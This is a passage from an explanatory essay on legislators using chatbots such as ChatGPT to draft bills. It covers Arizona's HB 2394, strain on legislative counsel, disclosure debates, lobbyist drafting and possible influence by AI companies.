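He is right that a legislator who introduces counsel's draft also answers for words that someone else wrote. But the comparison leaves out what a good drafter does before writing. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the US House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, would grill committee staff about their policy choices, the consequences and the alternatives before he and a colleague wrote the statutory language. Kolodin asked ChatGPT for a definition and got one, but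 a drafter like Hussey would probably have first asked him whether he wanted to cover fakes made without AI.

A staff lawyer can also explain the wording later. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who runs an AI consultancy, told McQue in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws* that nobody can hold an AI to account because it can't explain why it chose its words. That is a little overstated, since a chatbot will give reasons if asked, but they may not be the real ones. A chatbot also has no job or law license to lose. The legislator must then explain the wording, and Kolodin had turned to ChatGPT because he couldn't describe the technology himself.

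Andrew Maynard, an Arizona State University professor who serves on its faculty ethics committee on AI, told KJZZ that using AI to help write such a bill wasn't necessarily good or bad. He said the ethics depend on the user's intentions and whether the user takes responsibility. Kolodin does fairly well by that standard, since he wanted a workable definition and publicly defended the one he got. But a legislator can meet that standard and still adopt a bad definition.

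### Can a legislator check an answer he needed help with?

Kolodin lacked technical knowledge, so it was hard for him to tell whether ChatGPT's answer was right. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, warned McQue that policymakers may be "seduced" by the speed and polish of AI output, and that language models tend to show too little uncertainty.

South Dakota senator Hulse was in a better position because she knew how to check ChatGPT's results, having done the same kind of research by hand in law school. She used it to find out how other states handled an issue, and her research helped a colleague write amendments, News From The States reported.

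The usual reply is that a sponsor doesn't have to check a bill alone. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation, and that senior staff and then the members vet it. People also make serious drafting mistakes without AI. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea* describes how a single typo nearly brought down the Affordable Care Act, the main US health care law, before the Supreme Court excused the error in 2015.

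Review works only if at least one reviewer knows what the sponsor doesn't. HB 2394 needed a reviewer who understood the phrase "deep generative methods", and Kolodin never named one. He named two groups, the ACLU and the broadcasters' association, but neither is an obvious place to find such a person.

Review also takes time. An unnamed adviser to the House Office of Legislative Counsel, which drafts bills for members of the US House, said that repairing an AI-drafted bill now takes longer than writing a new one, according to Politico reporting quoted by The Next Web. The office had 78 attorneys in the first session of the current Congress, and 58% of its attorneys have less than ten years' service. In March 2026 its head, Warren Burke, told Congress that he was "bracing for AI to expand our workload".

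The office received 23,239 requests in the first 13 months of this Congress, only 5.7% more than in the same period of the previous one. If AI is straining the office, it is probably mainly because each outside draft takes longer to repair. Burke said this was often true of text from outside the office, whether a person or a computer wrote it.

The mistakes can be small but important. Someone who works with the office gave the example of a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states, which can exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a federal program. That definition would look correct to most readers, but it omits cases that nobody considered. The definition in HB 2394 has similar gaps.

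The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which provides Congress with nonpartisan analysis, tested six AI models on about 1,000 bills over two years. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reported that less than 3% of the resulting summaries met CRS standards. CRS director Karen Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that she was "not confident in the accuracy of AI models" to produce analysis for members.

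That result is weaker evidence than it looks. The service tested summaries rather than drafting, and a summary could fail for lacking coherence or relevance even if all its facts were right. Some of the models were probably out of date by the time Donfried testified. Still, drafting demands more than describing an existing bill, because a drafter has to anticipate cases that haven't happened yet.

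Hersey cited Stanford researchers who found that even specialized legal AI models, the kind Kolodin uses for research, invented material up to a third of the time.

### In what sense was HB 2394 a first?

MultiState called HB 2394 the first bill to meet all three of these conditions: it was drafted with AI's help, it regulated AI, and it became law. Other measures had met some of them.

| Measure | AI's part | Why it wasn't the "first" |
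|---|---|---|
| US House resolution on AI, early 2023 | ChatGPT wrote all of it | It stalled in committee |
| Massachusetts bill on AI models, 2023 | ChatGPT helped draft it | It had not become law |
| New York bill, 2023 | AI helped draft it | It did not pass |
| California resolution, August 2023 | AI helped draft it | It made a statement and did not regulate AI |
| Porto Alegre ordinance, October 2023 | ChatGPT wrote all of it | It dealt with water meters |

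Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, produced the House resolution by telling ChatGPT to act as him and write a resolution supporting congressional attention to AI, according to the legal publisher LexisNexis. A second Massachusetts bill drafted by ChatGPT, on AI in mental health care, appeared the same year.

MultiState could count only the cases it knew about. Both Maynard and Bill Kramer, the company's vice president and counsel, thought legislators were probably already using AI routinely to write bills, so an earlier example may have gone undisclosed. "Drafted with AI" also overstates ChatGPT's role in HB 2394, since it supplied at most one definition. The Porto Alegre ordinance has a better claim to be the first law written by AI, and Schneier on Security calls it the first known one.

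Kramer told KJZZ that most AI-drafted legislation so far had been a "gimmick", meant to win "visibility and a couple of friendly press reports". That description seems to fit the Massachusetts bill, whose sponsor, state senator Barry Finegold, put "drafted with the help of ChatGPT" in its title. Finegold told Hersey he wanted to make the point that federal lawmakers needed to get ahead of AI. Kolodin also enjoyed the publicity, but his bill was more than a gimmick because it gave people a new right to sue.

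### Should reviewers know that AI wrote a passage?

Sponsors who use AI as a gimmick at least disclose it. Finegold put ChatGPT in his bill's title, and the New York bill included a statement that AI had helped draft it, so legislators in both states could take AI's role into account. Kolodin and Ramiro Rosário, the council member behind the Porto Alegre ordinance, did not disclose their use of AI until after the votes.

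The argument for disclosure is that it lets reviewers give special scrutiny to passages a chatbot wrote. The counterargument is that they should judge the text on its merits. A court will interpret the definition in HB 2394 the same way whether it came from ChatGPT, legislative counsel or Kolodin. Disclosure could even do harm if it led legislators to reject good wording because a chatbot wrote it.

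The reply is right about what makes a text good, but reviewers have limited time and must choose what to check. If Kolodin had said in January that ChatGPT wrote the technical part and that he couldn't assess it himself, a committee member might have asked a computer scientist to read it, and he would have lost only his surprise.

Knowing who wrote a bill can also reveal its purpose. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, give an example in *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (Schneier on Security, March 2023). A 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict the commercial use of data about schoolchildren appealed to privacy advocates. Nobody could have learned from its text that Microsoft's lobbyists had requested it to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

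Schneier and Sanders approve of how Rosário used ChatGPT but think he should have told his colleagues before they voted. In *How to build AI for democracy*, they call more generally for transparency about when AI is used. A rule requiring disclosure would be hard to enforce. Their 2023 essay predicts that nobody will be able to detect AI's part in a text that people have later refined. According to The Next Web, one House staffer told Politico that colleagues who use AI tend not to talk about it because it still feels taboo.

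A general label saying that AI helped with a bill would also become less useful as AI use spreads. If nearly every bill had one, reviewers couldn't use it to decide where to look. A disclosure would be more useful if it identified the passage AI helped draft and who had checked it.

### Chatbots and lobbyists

Legislators were introducing other people's text long before ChatGPT, and much of it came from lobbyists. In a recent example involving Google, legislators in six states, including Arizona, introduced bills in early 2026 to regulate chatbots. The bills closely resembled an Oregon law but added exceptions favorable to AI companies, as Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported in March. Five of the six exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could exempt Meta and Google. Arizona's bill, HB 2311, limited its extra protections for children to "an account holder who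 is a minor", so a child using a chatbot without an account might not be covered.

Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. It is unclear how much of the wording Google supplied. An official at the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said that he hadn't seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the company's role.

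Legislators who sponsor bills drafted by lobbyists are as responsible for them as Kolodin is for his. But lobbyists' drafts carry a different risk, because a lobbyist may deliberately include an exception that benefits a client and the legislator may overlook it. ChatGPT had no client in Arizona. In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), Schneier and Sanders suggest that AI could help legislators with few resources draft bills "with fewer strings attached" than a lobbyist's model legislation.

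However, the companies that own AI models have their own interests. Monique Priestley, a Democratic state representative in Vermont who uses AI regularly, told McQue she worries about companies shaping their models' output to suit their policy goals. Hersey noted that every lawmaker interviewed for the MLex article used ChatGPT, which could give OpenAI considerable influence over political texts. HB 2394 shows no sign of such influence. Its definition specifically targets AI-generated fakes, which an AI company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to want.

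Priestley said policy staff worry that lobbyists could give AI-drafted amendments directly to a committee, bypassing legislative counsel, and that a provision could then become law without any lawyer having read it. She didn't know of a case where this had happened.

### Rules and practice in 2025 and 2026

Sanders and Schneier pointed out in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025) that a single legislator or assistant could use a chatbot to draft a bill without any change in legislative procedure. McQue wrote in April 2026 that no regulations limited the use of AI to write laws or required a human to draft them. Kansas legislators could use ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots without restriction, according to KMUW's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026).

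In surveys by the National Conference of State Legislatures, the share of legislative staff who reported using AI rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025. The number of legislatures with a formal AI policy stayed flat, according to *A State of the Art Welcome*, a newsletter on modernizing government. The true share of staff using AI is probably higher, because some may not want to admit it.

Members of the US House and interest groups can draft legislation with commercial chatbots, but lawyers in the House's legislative counsel office can't use them to review the results, according to Charlotte Lee, who helped design one of the office's software tools. She told Politico this was "a complete incongruency". The office has, however, organized a group of staff to evaluate Microsoft Copilot for tasks such as legal research.

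In June 2026, the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, submitted a summary of an amendment to the annual defense bill that still contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". A staff member had pasted in the chatbot's answer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). "Most staff use it," Luna wrote. She said AI hadn't written the amendment itself. Politico found no entirely AI-written bill that had reached a vote in either chamber of Congress, but AI use is so rarely disclosed that such a bill could easily go unnoticed.

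Some governments plan to go much further than individual legislators have. In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to write new laws and revise existing ones, under a new Regulatory Intelligence Office. AI would suggest changes using a database that links laws to court judgments and government services, according to Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025). The government expected to issue legislation up to 70% faster. Speed is probably not the main benefit, according to Schneier on Security, because negotiating a law usually takes much longer than drafting it. It is also harder to hold anyone responsible for a bad law there than in Arizona, because voters can't remove the country's hereditary rulers.

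McQue wrote that the Trump administration was reportedly planning to use Google's Gemini to draft federal transportation regulations. Such regulations can affect the driverless taxis operated by Google's sister company, Waymo, so Priestley's worry about a model's owner would apply directly.

Agency rules also don't normally need a vote in Congress, so fewer elected officials examine the wording. The public can comment on proposed rules, and agencies must consider those comments. But Calo fears that AI-written comments will flood the process and that agencies will start to ignore comments, including those from people the rule would affect.

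### What would better models fix?

Better models should make fewer of the mistakes that worry legislative counsel, such as wrong citations and definitions that leave someone out. Ordinary software can already help with some of these. The House office's Comparative Print Suite shows how a bill would change existing federal law and returns an error when it can't confidently place an amendment. Better models might also handle the crossed-out text that gave Kolodin trouble in 2024.

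A legislator could also use a model to do some of what Hussey did. TaxProf Blog suggests working back and forth with AI on the policy and the text, instead of asking for a finished bill. Kolodin has since done some of this by asking ChatGPT for counterarguments to his drafts. If he had asked it in January 2024 which fakes his definition would miss, he might have found some of the gaps himself.

However, greater accuracy could make review less careful. Legislators who rarely find a mistake have less reason to keep looking, and the mistakes that remain will probably be harder to spot. Better models also can't settle what a law ought to do. Legislators must still decide whether Arizona should regulate misleading edits made without AI, a question about free speech and elections, even if a model can draft either version perfectly.

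Schneier and Sanders worry most about power, a problem that better models could make worse. In a 2023 essay, they discuss "microlegislation", political scientist Amy McKay's term for small provisions that serve narrow interests. A capable model could generate huge numbers of possible amendments, estimate which would benefit a client most, and predict whether readers would notice the effect. They later wrote that AI could also make laws far more complex, with separate rules for thousands of special cases. Legislators would then find it harder to understand what they were voting for, even if the text contained no errors.

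Their remedies are narrower bills, more time between amendments and votes, and fuller disclosure of what lobbyists ask legislators to do. None of these depends on detecting AI. HB 2394 was already a short bill on one subject, and the legislature had it for about four months. Disclosure rules for lobbyists wouldn't have revealed ChatGPT's part in it, because the sponsor himself brought the chatbot's text to the legislature.
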